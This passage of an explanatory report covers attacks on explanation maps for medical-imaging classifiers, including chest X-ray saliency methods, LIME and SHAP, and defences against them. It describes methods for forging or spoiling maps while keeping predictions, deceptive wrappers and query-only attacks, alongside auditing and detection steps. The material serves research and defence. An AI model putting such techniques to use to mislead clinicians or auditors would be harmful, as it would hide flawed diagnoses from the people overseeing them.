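$x$ is the original image, $f(x)$ is the network's prediction for it and $I(x)$ is its attribution map. The term $\phi$ is the average credit that the new map gives to the $k$ pixels that ranked highest in the original map, so minimising it reduces their importance. $L$ is the usual classification loss, which rises as the network moves away from its original prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between changing the map and preserving the prediction. To make the map resemble a chosen target, an attacker can replace $\phi$ with the distance between the new map and that target.

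The program starts from the original image and repeats three steps up to 100 times:

1. Calculate which way to nudge each pixel to reduce the total.
2. Make the nudges, and pull back any pixel that has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ or left the valid range.
3. Keep the result if it has the lowest $\phi$ so far and the network still predicts the same class.

Step 3 preserves the predicted class but not its probability, so a network's confidence in pneumonia could fall from 0.95 to 0.55 and the attack would still count as leaving the prediction unchanged.

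Repetto and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 2/255. An ordinary digital image stores brightness in 256 levels, from 0 for black to 255 for white, so each pixel can change by at most two levels up or down. X-ray files often have more levels. In a 12-bit file, which has 4,096, the same fraction of the range is about 32 levels, but the difference in brightness on the screen is just as small.

### Why two grey levels can be enough

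The idea goes back to two papers from 2019. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou made small changes to images that altered the explanation maps, without aiming for any particular result. Dombrowski and colleagues then made the map match a target of their choice. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2023) points out that this required full access to the network.

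Dombrowski and colleagues called their paper *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*. The geometry in question is curvature, meaning how quickly the slope of the network's output changes from one image to a slightly different one. If $\delta$ is the change to the image, and $H$ is the matrix of the score's second derivatives, then

$$\nabla f(x+\delta)\approx\nabla f(x)+H\delta,\qquad f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta.$$

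A plain gradient map shows $\nabla f$, so the attacker needs a $\delta$ for which $H\delta$ is large but the two correction terms in the second formula are small or cancel out. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels to adjust, which gives the attacker a great many combinations to choose from.

An invented network shows how this works for a single pixel. As the pixel gets brighter, a ripple raises and lowers the network's score by 0.002, repeating every four grey levels. At its steepest, the ripple has a slope of 0.80, enough to raise the score by 0.80 between black and white if the slope stayed constant. Two grey levels further on, the ripple is falling just as steeply. A change of 2/255 therefore takes the pixel's gradient from +0.80 to −0.80, while the ripple adds nothing to the score at either point.

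### Opposite predictions with similar maps

In the main test on chest X-rays, *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2023), Zhang, Chao and colleagues trained two convolutional networks to detect five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They used 191,229 frontal films from CheXpert, a public Stanford collection, but only 202 of them for testing. They then attacked seven gradient-based methods in two ways.

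The first attack changed the prediction and kept the map as it was. In one example, the network's probability for atelectasis (the collapse of part of a lung) fell from 67.1% to 2%, while the maps highlighted much the same regions. The second attack kept the prediction and shifted the map's highlighting towards a square in the top right corner of the film, where there was no disease. The table gives averages over the five findings for one of the networks, DenseNet-121, which has the same design as CheXNet. Its AUROC on the original films was 0.88.

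| Method | First attack: AUROC | First attack: SSIM with original map | Second attack: SSIM with original map | Second attack: SSIM with corner target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| XRAI | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

The AUROC stayed at 0.88 during the second attack. XRAI sums Integrated Gradients over regions of the image, so scoring whole regions, as LIME also does, offered no protection here.

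An AUROC near 0 is much worse than guessing, because it means the network ranked almost every healthy film above the diseased ones. Reversing the network's original ranking would have given 0.12, since the pairs of films it had ranked wrongly would then be in the right order. AUROCs below 0.12 suggest that the first attack pushed each score away from the film's true label, which a real attacker might not know.

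Large blank areas can keep SSIM high, so a score of 0.76 doesn't by itself show that a map stayed the same. For comparison, the second attack did move the maps, and their SSIM with the originals was between 0.32 and 0.54 across both networks, well below the 0.76 to 0.88 from the first attack.

Zhang and colleagues also propose the prediction–saliency correlation. They measure how much each prediction and each map changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical), and then correlate the two sets of changes. If the maps track the predictions, the correlation should be high. It was at most 0.26 in the first attack and 0.13 in the second. Low values are expected because each attack was designed to change either the prediction or the map while holding the other still. The values therefore show how well the attacks worked, not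 how closely maps follow predictions on ordinary films.

The same team repeated both attacks on 7,022 MRI images of brain tumours, with a third network, and reached similar conclusions. They also warn that several explanation methods can agree on an altered image while none of them is faithful to the prediction, so a clinician can't rule out tampering by running a second gradient-based method.

### A vendor's prototype

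Zhang and colleagues then tried the first attack on a commercial vendor's chest X-ray system. They had no access to its internals, so they altered the films to mislead three networks of their own and ran the altered films through the vendor's system, which produced its own maps. The system's average AUROC over four findings fell by 8.6%, while the SSIM between its maps for the original and altered films stayed above 0.88.

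This is weaker evidence than the tests on the team's own networks, because if the predictions change only moderately on average, the maps should too. The published examples are more worrying, because in those films the predicted probabilities changed a lot and the maps barely did. The experiment shows that an attacker can do some damage without access to the network. But the team didn't report moving the prototype's maps to a corner, so it isn't known whether that attack also works on the prototype. The vendor had supplied a research prototype, although the paper's discussion refers to "commercial AI software".

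### Could radiologists see the changes?

Two radiologists, both co-authors of the study, looked at 270 pairs of films, each an original and its altered version, and tried to pick out the altered one. They had first practised on 150 labelled pairs. The reader with two years' experience in chest imaging was right 63 times (23.3%), and the reader with 15 years' experience was right 121 times (44.8%).

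Zhang and colleagues take these scores as evidence that the changes are hard to see, and suggest that experience may help. But guessing would have produced about 135 correct answers, give or take eight. The more experienced reader's 121 is compatible with guessing, since a score at least that far from 135 would come up by chance about one time in ten, but the other reader's 63 is too low to be explained that way. That reader must have been able to tell the two films apart in some way, but was mistaking the original for the altered one. Reversing this reader's answers would have made 76.7% of them correct.

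A simpler explanation would be that the readers could decline to answer and the researchers counted those pairs as wrong, but the paper doesn't mention such an option. If there was none, the result suggests that the alterations left a visible trace that the reader misinterpreted. In practice, a radiologist would see only the altered film, which makes the task harder than comparing two films side by side.

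### Skin, retina and chest images

Repetto and colleagues tested the attack described at the start of this section on more networks and more explanation methods. They used three datasets from MedMNIST: photographs of skin lesions, scans of the retina, and chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia. They applied eight explanation methods to four convolutional networks and two methods to four transformers, and attacked 100 random images per method.

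The results below are for DenseNet-121 on the children's X-rays. SSIM compares the maps before and after the attack. The last column shows a measure that the team devised. They blur both maps slightly, scale each so that its values add up to 1, and subtract the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them from 1. A highlight that has moved only to a neighbouring pixel still gets some credit.

| Method | SSIM | Agreement after blurring |
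|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| FinerCAM | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Plain gradient | 0.32 | 0.75 |

Plain gradients rank last on one measure and first on the other. Their maps usually look like fine speckle across the whole image, so two maps probably overlap broadly even when the individual specks differ.

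SmoothGrad had the highest or joint-highest SSIM in 11 of the 12 combinations of convolutional network and dataset. The ripple example suggests that this is because SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the image, which largely cancels out the ripple's upward and downward slopes. Noise with a standard deviation of two grey levels would reduce the ripple's slope from 0.80 to less than 0.01.

But SmoothGrad can also be attacked. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, its maps moved to the corner about as easily as the other methods' maps. This doesn't contradict Repetto and colleagues' results, because the two studies used different attacks, and Repetto and colleagues only tried to reduce the importance assigned to the top pixels. A steady map may also be a poor guide to the network, as SmoothGrad's maps of tagged knee X-rays were in Adebayo and colleagues' test.

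On the transformers, AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), was much steadier than LibraGrad. With one transformer on the children's X-rays, the SSIM after the attack was 0.92 for AttnLRP and 0.27 for LibraGrad. By contrast, *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of medical imaging studies, lists LRP and guided backpropagation as the methods most vulnerable to noise and reports that their maps changed by more than 40% under minor perturbations. The networks and the kinds of perturbation differ, and a ranking from one setting may not hold in another.

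### Changes that nobody intended

Images also change without deliberate manipulation, because scanners have different contrast settings, archives compress files, and sensors add noise. Repetto and colleagues simulated reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise on all the test images. The table shows the SSIM between the maps before and after each change, for ResNet-50 on the skin photographs.

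| Method | Deliberate attack | Lower contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Grad-CAM++ was the most stable method under natural changes when measured by structural similarity (SSIM) and by agreement after blurring, but SmoothGrad did better on pixel-by-pixel distance. A hospital that tested Grad-CAM++ by lowering the contrast of a few images would find its maps very stable, but would not learn how they respond to a deliberate attack.

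In SmoothGrad's row, an attack designed to change the maps altered them no more than a slight loss of contrast did, and the figures for the other convolutional networks are also close together. The most likely reason is that SmoothGrad adds fresh random noise every time it runs, so its maps differ between two runs on the same image, as LIME's do. Much of the difference in the table could come from this randomness rather than from the changes to the image. Running SmoothGrad twice on the unaltered photographs would show how much of it does.

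The two columns on the right also need careful interpretation. Compression reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on the skin photographs from 0.91 to 0.77, and speckle noise reduced it to 0.73. The network clearly responded differently to many of the altered images, so a faithful map should change too. Only the contrast test, where accuracy was still 0.90, comes close to measuring the instability of the explanations alone, and Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ did well on it.

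### From DeepLIFT to Deep SHAP

Neither medical study tested any version of SHAP, but Repetto and colleagues tested DeepLIFT, on which Deep SHAP is based. DeepLIFT uses a single reference image, while Deep SHAP averages the results over a set of background images, so the two calculations are essentially the same when that set contains only one image.

DeepLIFT's vulnerability therefore suggests that Deep SHAP may be vulnerable too. In Repetto and colleagues' tests, the SSIM between DeepLIFT's maps before and after the attack ranged from 0.38 to 0.86, depending on the network and the dataset. Deep SHAP could be somewhat steadier because it averages over its reference images. A pattern tuned to one reference may move the results for others in different directions, so some of the changes would cancel out. But an attacker who knew the reference images could tune the pattern to the average directly.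 These results provide little evidence about KernelSHAP or Partition SHAP, which don't use the network's internals.

### Attacks without access to the network

The attacks on the medical networks used derivatives from inside a network, either the one under attack or a substitute. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues' method, AttaXAI, needs only the class probabilities and the explanation map, which some products may show to their users. It adds random patterns to the image and measures how close each altered image's explanation comes to the target map and how far the probabilities have moved. It uses these measurements to estimate how to change the image, then repeats the process with new random patterns around the improved image.

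The AttaXAI paper tested its attack on five explanation methods, including DeepLIFT. For each combination of network and method, it used 100 random pairs of everyday photographs and tried to give one photograph the other's explanation map. Each attack used up to 50,000 queries, although many stopped making progress after about 25,000. The predicted class never changed, and the published maps look almost identical to their targets. The paper concludes that plain gradients were the easiest to manipulate and guided backpropagation the hardest, but on one of the networks guided backpropagation was among the easiest.

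AttaXAI has no equivalent of the 2/255 limit. The quantity it minimises includes terms for the map and the probabilities, but none that keeps the image close to the original. On one network, the image's distance from the original more than tripled between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, while the map's distance from its target fell by only about a third, so an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed would do better to stop early.

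In principle, AttaXAI could attack LIME or KernelSHAP, since it needs only their maps, but this would take much more computation. If each map requires 1,000 masked images, then 50,000 maps require 50 million classifications for a single film. At 1,000 classifications a second, that would take about 14 hours. LIME's random variation between runs would also make it harder to determine whether a change had helped.

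Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, avoid the long search. Their attack on a photograph of a dog, for example, finds the class that the network considers second most likely, perhaps "cat", and takes a photograph that the network classifies as a cat with great confidence. It computes that photograph's map, picks out the pixels with the most credit, and blends them faintly into the picture of the dog:

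$$\hat x_i=(1-\alpha)\,x_i+\alpha\,\bar x_i.$$

Here $\bar x$ is the cat photograph and $\alpha$ is the strength of the blend. At $\alpha=0.03$, the weakest setting, a chosen pixel can change by up to eight grey levels, and the other pixels don't change.

Of the four attacks, this is the only one the researchers tried on a version of SHAP, called Deep SHAP. The table shows how much Deep SHAP's maps changed at the weakest setting, as a percentage of the original map's total, on two networks for everyday photographs. For comparison, the researchers also added random noise to the same share of the image.

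| Share of pixels | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 5% | 27.2% | 29.1% | 54.2% | 23.2% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 71.9% | 31.5% |
| 20% | 49.0% | 41.9% | 88.6% | 41.1% |

The network's confidence in its prediction changed by less than 1.5 percentage points on average in all of these cases. On the transformer (ViT-B16), the attack changed the maps about twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, noise changed them slightly more than the attack when only 1% or 5% of the pixels were altered, at every strength tested, although Pesce and colleagues say that their method significantly outperforms noise. The ResNet-18 results are a bigger problem for Deep SHAP than for the attack, because faint random noise in 5% of the pixels changed its maps by more than a quarter. The measure adds up small differences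 across the image, though, so a map that changed by 29% might still look much the same to a doctor.

The attacker can't choose where the map's highlights will go, so the method is better suited to spoiling explanations than to forging them. It also needs a single runner-up class, which a network that detects several findings on the same chest film, as Zhang and colleagues' did, doesn't have. Pesce and colleagues leave that case to future work.

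### How far LIME and KernelSHAP are protected

LIME and KernelSHAP compare the scores of whole masked images instead of measuring gradients, so a tiny ripple barely affects them. The ripple in the invented network can change the difference between two scores by at most 0.004, even though it can reverse the pixel's gradient.

The Shapley formula gives a more general limit. Suppose altering the film changes the score of every masked copy by at most $\eta$. A region's Shapley value is an average of differences between two such scores. Each difference can change by at most $2\eta$, so the Shapley value can't change by more than $2\eta$ either. The same limit applies to LIME if it uses every possible mask with equal weights. If a network's scores are stable under small changes, its exact SHAP values are stable too. Gradients have no such guarantee, because they can change sharply while the score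 hardly changes.

The limit is useful only if $\eta$ is small, and it covers the masked copies as well as the complete film. On the three-region film, suppose the attacker's pattern leaves the model's output at 0.90 for the complete film and 0.10 for the blank one, but raises it from 0.20 to 0.60 for copies that show only the opacity and lowers it from 0.60 to 0.20 for those that show only the marker. SHAP's credits for the marker and the opacity then swap, and the opacity gets 0.60. The credits still add up to 0.80, and the diagnosis hasn't changed.

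It is still unknown whether a faint pattern could do this to a real network. Zhang and colleagues showed that small changes can lower the score of a complete film from 67.1% to 2%, and there is no reason to expect masked copies to be more stable. But this is harder than changing one gradient map, because hiding a region also removes the attacker's changes to it, and the pattern would have to work on hundreds of different masked copies at once without changing the score of the complete film.

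Another weak point in LIME is its division of the image into superpixels, which doesn't involve the network. Noise can change the superpixels' sizes, so an attacker could look for pixel changes that move a boundary across an opacity. As with Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector, this could sharply reduce the credit LIME gives the opacity, without necessarily changing the classifier's score for the complete film. Dividing every film into the same grid of squares would prevent this.

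## Detecting and resisting manipulation

The scaffolding attack has the most published defences. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, traces the attack to the out-of-distribution inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP send to a classifier. An auditor can make those inputs more realistic or use them to detect inconsistencies in the classifier's outputs. Attacks that retrain the network or alter the film exploit other weaknesses and need other defences.

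### Making the test images realistic

A wrapped classifier can hide its shortcut only if its detector recognises enough of the masked images. Suppose the detector catches a random share $q$ of the masked copies of the three-region film. The expected SHAP values are then $0.60(1-q)$ for the marker and $0.20+0.60q$ for the opacity, so the marker no longer ranks first alone once the detector catches a third of the copies. To keep the marker first, a realistic fill would have to make the detector miss more than two-thirds of them.

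LIME-G, a version of LIME, fills the hidden regions with content from a generative model. To test how well this removes an object, Agarwal and Nguyen cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs and filled the holes in four ways. A network classified 92.3% of the intact photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 26.4% when a blur replaced the bird, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with generated content and 4.4% with random noise. Generated content therefore removes more of the evidence than grey. Noise removes the most, but any detector of altered images would spot it.

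LIME-G's maps also varied less between random seeds than LIME's and located objects slightly better (an error of 26.6% against 28.1%). Agarwal and Nguyen used everyday photographs and did not test LIME-G against a wrapped classifier. A supplier could respond by training the detector on the output of a similar generator. That might not be difficult, because the generator performed poorly when much of the image was missing, as it is in most of LIME's masked copies. When it had only a bird to work from and had to fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks there.

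Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, tested their defence against an informed attacker. The title refers to cars whose software recognised emissions tests. They used the same three tables of personal data as Slack and colleagues, and trained three generators to produce new rows that resemble the real ones. Their version of LIME uses complete generated rows, while their version of SHAP uses generated rows as background data. Two of the generators can make the background rows resemble the person whose prediction is being explained. For an X-ray, the equivalent would be to fill in an adult's hidden lung from films of similar adults rather than a child's.

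Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja gave the attacker the same generators, so that the detector could learn to recognise their output. Two of the three generators still made LIME considerably harder to fool on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. Many columns in Communities and Crime are shares of a population that must add up to 1, and they think that the generators failed to learn this rule but the attacker's detector learned it. The third generator made LIME easier to fool than before. SHAP improved less than LIME, perhaps because it still mixes generated values with the person's own values, and the combination can be unrealistic even when both parts are plausible.

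X-rays follow strict rules, such as the alignment of the ribs, and if a generator breaks one, the detector can use the error to identify the generated samples. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja left images to future work. They also found that their version of LIME gave considerably different explanations from the original even for classifiers that were not built to deceive, while the explanations from their version of SHAP hardly changed. An auditor who switches to generated samples to guard against manipulation may therefore get a different LIME map for reasons unrelated to manipulation.

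### Catching a wrapped classifier

In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer use the unrealistic inputs to detect a wrapped classifier, because its decision on such an input will often differ from its decisions on similar real cases. Their procedure has four steps.

1. The auditor collects real cases and records the classifier's decision on each.
2. For every new input, the program finds the 15 most similar cases in this collection.
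3. It gives the input a score based on whether those neighbours received the same decision.
4. It compares the average score of other real cases with that of the explainer's altered copies.

The score in step 3 is

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}},$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to the farthest neighbour with the same decision as the input and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to the farthest neighbour with a different one. If no neighbour of one kind exists, that distance counts as infinite. An input that agrees with all its neighbours scores 1, and one that disagrees with all of them scores 0. Mixed neighbourhoods usually score somewhere around 0.5, so most of the information comes from the unanimous ones.

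This trap would catch the wrapped three-region classifier. It gives a copy with the marker visible and the opacity hidden a score of 0.10 and doesn't flag it, but it gives real films with a marker and no opacity a score of 0.60 and flags all of them.

Carmichael and Scheirer measure the gap in step 4 as the area between the two sets of scores, which amounts to the average score for real cases minus the average for altered copies. A large gap suggests a wrapper.

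| Dataset | LIME, honest classifier | LIME, wrapped | SHAP, honest classifier | SHAP, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For SHAP, any cut-off between 0 and 0.12 separates the wrapped classifiers from the unwrapped ones. For LIME, the cut-off has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, and the values on either side of it each varied by about 0.01 between runs. Carmichael and Scheirer found this range by looking at the results, but an auditor with a single unknown classifier wouldn't know where to put the cut-off, and a LIME gap of 0.12 could come from either kind of classifier.

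They also use the scores to repair the explanation. The program discards altered copies with abnormally low scores and makes new ones until it has enough. On COMPAS, race became the most important feature again in most explanations. In one case, the LIME attack on Communities and Crime with a single decoy, the repair did not make race the most important feature again, but the wrapper could still be detected from the gap.

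This defence would be harder to use on scans. COMPAS has seven features, so similar defendants are easy to identify, but the X-ray that matches most closely pixel by pixel may just be one where the patient stood in the same position. Networks without a wrapper also respond oddly to masked images, as the "jigsaw puzzle" answers to LIME's grey patches showed, so the gap could be large for them too, and the repair could discard nearly every copy. More realistic fills would help with both problems.

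A supplier could also evade this test by retraining the network. The test uses only yes/no decisions, and the retrained three-region classifier flagged exactly the same masked copies as the original, even though its LIME coefficients changed a great deal. The two classifiers would therefore get identical scores.

### Combining LIME and SHAP

*SHLIME* combines the two methods by multiplying each feature's LIME coefficient by its SHAP value. The idea comes from Slack and colleagues' finding that LIME and SHAP fail at different levels of detector accuracy. On COMPAS, the combined method's accuracy stayed above about 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached roughly 0.75, and then declined more slowly than LIME's.

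The developers had only detectors trained against either LIME or SHAP alone. They acknowledge that a fair comparison requires a detector built for the combination, and a supplier could build one even though they did not.

Multiplication is also an odd way to catch an attack that fools only one of the methods. If the attack pushes race's LIME coefficient to 0, the product is 0 however large race's SHAP value is. The decoy's product will also be close to 0, because its SHAP value is small, so small random errors determine which feature ranks first. *SHLIME* describes SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1, but they can be negative, and the product of two negative values is positive. A region that both methods score as evidence against pneumonia would therefore appear as evidence for it. An auditor could instead investigate whenever either method ranks the suspicious feature highly, though this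 would produce more false alarms.

A radiologist who compares several maps side by side faces a similar problem. If each of three methods misses a hidden marker on 20% of films, all three would miss it on only 0.8% of films if the misses were independent, but could miss it on the same 20% if the misses had a common cause. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all hide parts of the image, so an attacker with one good detector could fool all of them. On the wrapped three-region film, LIME and SHAP produce the same misleading map. Gradient-based maps share other weaknesses, and both Dimanov and colleagues' retraining and one variant of Noppel and colleagues' backdoor misled several methods at once.

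Colour scales can also make explanations appear to agree. The exercise from the MICCAI Educational Challenge stretches each map to its own full colour range and includes a warning that this makes weak and strong explanations look equally intense. Three maps may therefore show vivid patches over the same lung even if the network's output barely depends on that lung.

Agreement between explanation methods is more informative when the methods have different weaknesses. A KernelSHAP map of the finished product and a Deep SHAP map of the network inside it would probably disagree if the product contained a wrapper. The methods also disagree fairly often when nobody has tampered with the product, so disagreement is a reason to investigate further, not proof of fraud.

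### Defences against retrained networks

When the supplier has trained a model to produce deceptive maps, an auditor can try a type of map that the supplier did not train against. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) begins with an attack on Grad-CAM that trains networks to highlight meaningless areas, such as the image borders, while keeping the usual accuracy and the usual spread of the map. It then proposes an alternative to Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM explains the raw score of one class, while DiffGradCAM explains the difference between that score and the average score of the other classes.

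The difference matters because a network with several mutually exclusive classes decides by comparing their scores. Adding the same quantity to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged but can move the highlights of an ordinary Grad-CAM map. Subtracting the average of the other scores from a class's score cancels this quantity. The new maps matched Grad-CAM's for networks that had not been manipulated, and they resisted the manipulation much better. The tests used photographs from iris scanners and everyday images. A supplier who knew that the auditor would use DiffGradCAM could try training the network to produce misleading DiffGradCAM maps instead.

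Another approach compares the suspect network with others trained for the same task. Carmichael and Scheirer describe a study by Schneider, Meske and Vlachos that used 35 comparison networks to look for manipulated Grad-CAM explanations. Schneider and colleagues concluded that detection is difficult without domain knowledge. Comparing the networks' maps also wouldn't reveal a shortcut that they had all learned from the same films.

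### Classifiers that resist small changes to the image

The review *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) suggests smoothing the network to make gradient-based maps harder to manipulate. Many networks pass their internal values through the ReLU function, $\max(0,x)$, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $x=0$. Replacing ReLU with the softplus function, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta x})$, rounds off this corner. A smaller $\beta$ makes the slope change more gradually but also changes the network's scores, so a map computed with heavy smoothing explains a slightly different network from the one that made the diagnosis.

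Developers can also make the predictions themselves more stable. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) took one ordinary network and five that other researchers had trained to resist small changes. They retrained only the last layer of each on 9,246 X-rays with and without fractures. They then tried to make the networks give wrong answers on 506 test films by changing each pixel by up to four grey levels out of 255.

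To examine the maps, they asked specialists to mark the important points of the fracture on 69 films. The paper variously describes the specialists as one orthopaedic surgeon, a radiologist or two surgeons. The last two columns give the share of these points that fell within the top 5% of each map's pixels.

| Network | Accuracy, original films | Accuracy, attacked films | Fracture points found, plain gradient | Fracture points found, Integrated Gradients |
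|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 99.2% | 87.0% | 31.7% | 29.1% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 82.2% | 26.0% | 23.2% |
| NIG | 97.6% | 79.5% | 20.9% | 20.6% |
| Revisiting | 99.0% | 78.9% | 33.3% | 26.3% |
| Light | 98.6% | 69.4% | 17.5% | 9.8% |
| Standard | 93.5% | 0% | 10.4% | 3.6% |

The attack made the ordinary network misclassify every film. The top 5% of pixels in a random map would contain about 5% of the fracture points, so the ordinary network's Integrated Gradients map did no better than chance, while MeanSparse's did almost six times as well. Even the best map missed two-thirds of the points. Robustness didn't exactly predict how well a network's map matched the fracture points, since the Revisiting network came fourth under attack but had the best plain-gradient map.

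Najafi and colleagues conclude that more robust networks produce maps closer to what a specialist would mark. The networks differ in design as well as in robustness, so the comparison can't separate their effects. About half of the 506 test films showed fractures, but only 69 of these remained after the team removed rotated and duplicate images, so the accuracy figures count many fractures several times.

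The overlap measures plausibility, and the attack targeted predictions. Najafi and colleagues observed that the focus of robust networks often stayed on the anatomy under adversarial noise, but they did not try to change a map while keeping the prediction, and they did not use LIME or SHAP. There is still some reason to expect a benefit for SHAP, because a network with more stable scores should have more stable SHAP maps if that stability extends to masked films. An attacker could respond with larger changes than the network was trained on, or with a more thorough search than the ten steps used here.

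Robustness to small pixel changes does not protect against a dishonest supplier. A bright metal marker is still visible after a change of four grey levels, so a robust network can rely on it as easily as an ordinary one can.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) checks incoming radiological images for attacks without changing the network. The program disturbs each image and measures how the prediction changes. An attacked image depends on a precise pattern of pixels, so its prediction should respond differently from a normal image's. The paper reports unusually high detection rates and claims that an attacker can't adapt to the method. That claim is doubtful, because an attacker who knows which disturbances the program uses can search for a pattern that survives them. Zhang and colleagues' attack worked against SmoothGrad even though SmoothGrad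 averages over noisy copies of the image. A check on predictions may also miss an attack that changes only the explanation map.

### Auditing the classifier without relying on maps

An auditor who wants to know whether a pneumonia classifier relies on hospital markers can test this directly. The steps below expose different attacks.

| Step | Exposes | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or exchange the suspected shortcut realistically | A suspected shortcut hidden by a wrapper, by retraining or by biased background data | Shortcuts that nobody suspects; a wrapper that recognises the edit |
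| Test on films from other hospitals | Shortcuts that don't work there, however the supplier hid them | Shortcuts that work everywhere, such as chest tubes |
| Draw the background data independently | Biased sampling and poisoned background data | Wrappers and retrained networks |
| Obtain the weights | Wrappers, shuffled scores and maps taken from another model | Retrained networks and planted triggers |
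| Compare films with the scanner's originals | Films altered after the scan | Anything the supplier did to the classifier |

**Removing the shortcut.** The auditor exchanges markers between films and counts how many decisions change, then repeats the exchange with random patches of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did. If the marker determines the decision on at least 5% of films, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The edit must look natural, because the wrapped classifier switches to its innocuous model if the detector detects a seam. On a film with an opacity and a marker, replacing the marker with convincing blank film lowers the classifier's score from 0.90 to 0.20 and exposes the shortcut, but a detectable seam leaves the score at 0.90. Radiographers could avoid digital editing, and therefore seams, by using a different style of marker on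 some of their routine films for a few weeks.

**Films from other hospitals.** Testing on films from other hospitals can expose a shortcut that a wrapper or a retrained network hides from the explanation, because the diagnoses still depend on the shortcut and will get worse wherever it stops working. The auditor should calculate the AUROC for each hospital separately, since Zech and colleagues' network had a much higher AUROC on the combined films than at either hospital alone. The test also needs enough diseased patients. An AUROC near 0.8 is uncertain by roughly 0.08 in either direction with 39 of them, as in the Indiana films, and by less than 0.03 with 400. A good result doesn't show that the explanations are accurate, since a classifier that works at every hospital can still come with misleading ones.

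**Independent background data.** If the auditor also uses SHAP, the background films should be a large random sample from the hospital's own archive, not a set from the supplier. The auditor can learn more by calculating each map twice, once with background films that carry the marker and once with films that don't. For the honest three-region classifier, the marker's credit would be 0 in the first map and 0.60 in the second, and the difference shows how much the score depends on the marker. A wrapper would defeat this comparison if it recognised the test images.

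An auditor with access to the weights first runs the network and the finished product on the same real films. Their scores will differ if the supplier has handed over the innocuous model instead of the right network. The auditor then runs both on masked films, where the scores will differ if the product contains a wrapper. For the copy that shows the opacity without the marker, the network alone gives 0.20 and the product gives 0.90. The auditor can also randomise the weights and check whether the product's map changes. If it doesn't, the map may come from a different model.

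Neither comparison exposes a retrained network, because the network and the product are then the same. The first two steps can still reveal the shortcut that the retraining hides. A planted trigger is harder to find, because the network behaves normally without it and the auditor's films are unlikely to contain it.

The scanner can record a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes completely if a single pixel changes. Recalculating the hash just before the classifier runs shows whether the file has changed since the scan. Ordinary compression or resizing would also change the hash, so the hospital has to keep the original file and repeat any legitimate processing from it.

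## What clinicians and regulators can infer from the maps

A clinician reading one patient's film has a prediction and perhaps a coloured overlay, but can't exchange markers between films or randomise the network's weights as an auditor can. The overlay's practical value depends on whether it leads to better decisions, particularly when the prediction is wrong.

### Biased predictions with honest maps

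Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read vignettes, short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be the cause.

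The clinicians assessed two patients without help, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six with a model's scores, using a standard model for three patients and a biased one for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanation maps as well, and 231 to see only the scores.

Each clinician saw one of three biases. The biased model always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, or for COPD if the X-ray had passed through a particular image filter. The trial didn't test LIME or SHAP. Its registration, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, identifies the maps as Grad-CAM and states that they appeared whenever a score was above 50 out of 100.

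| Model | Maps shown | Change in accuracy from baseline (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
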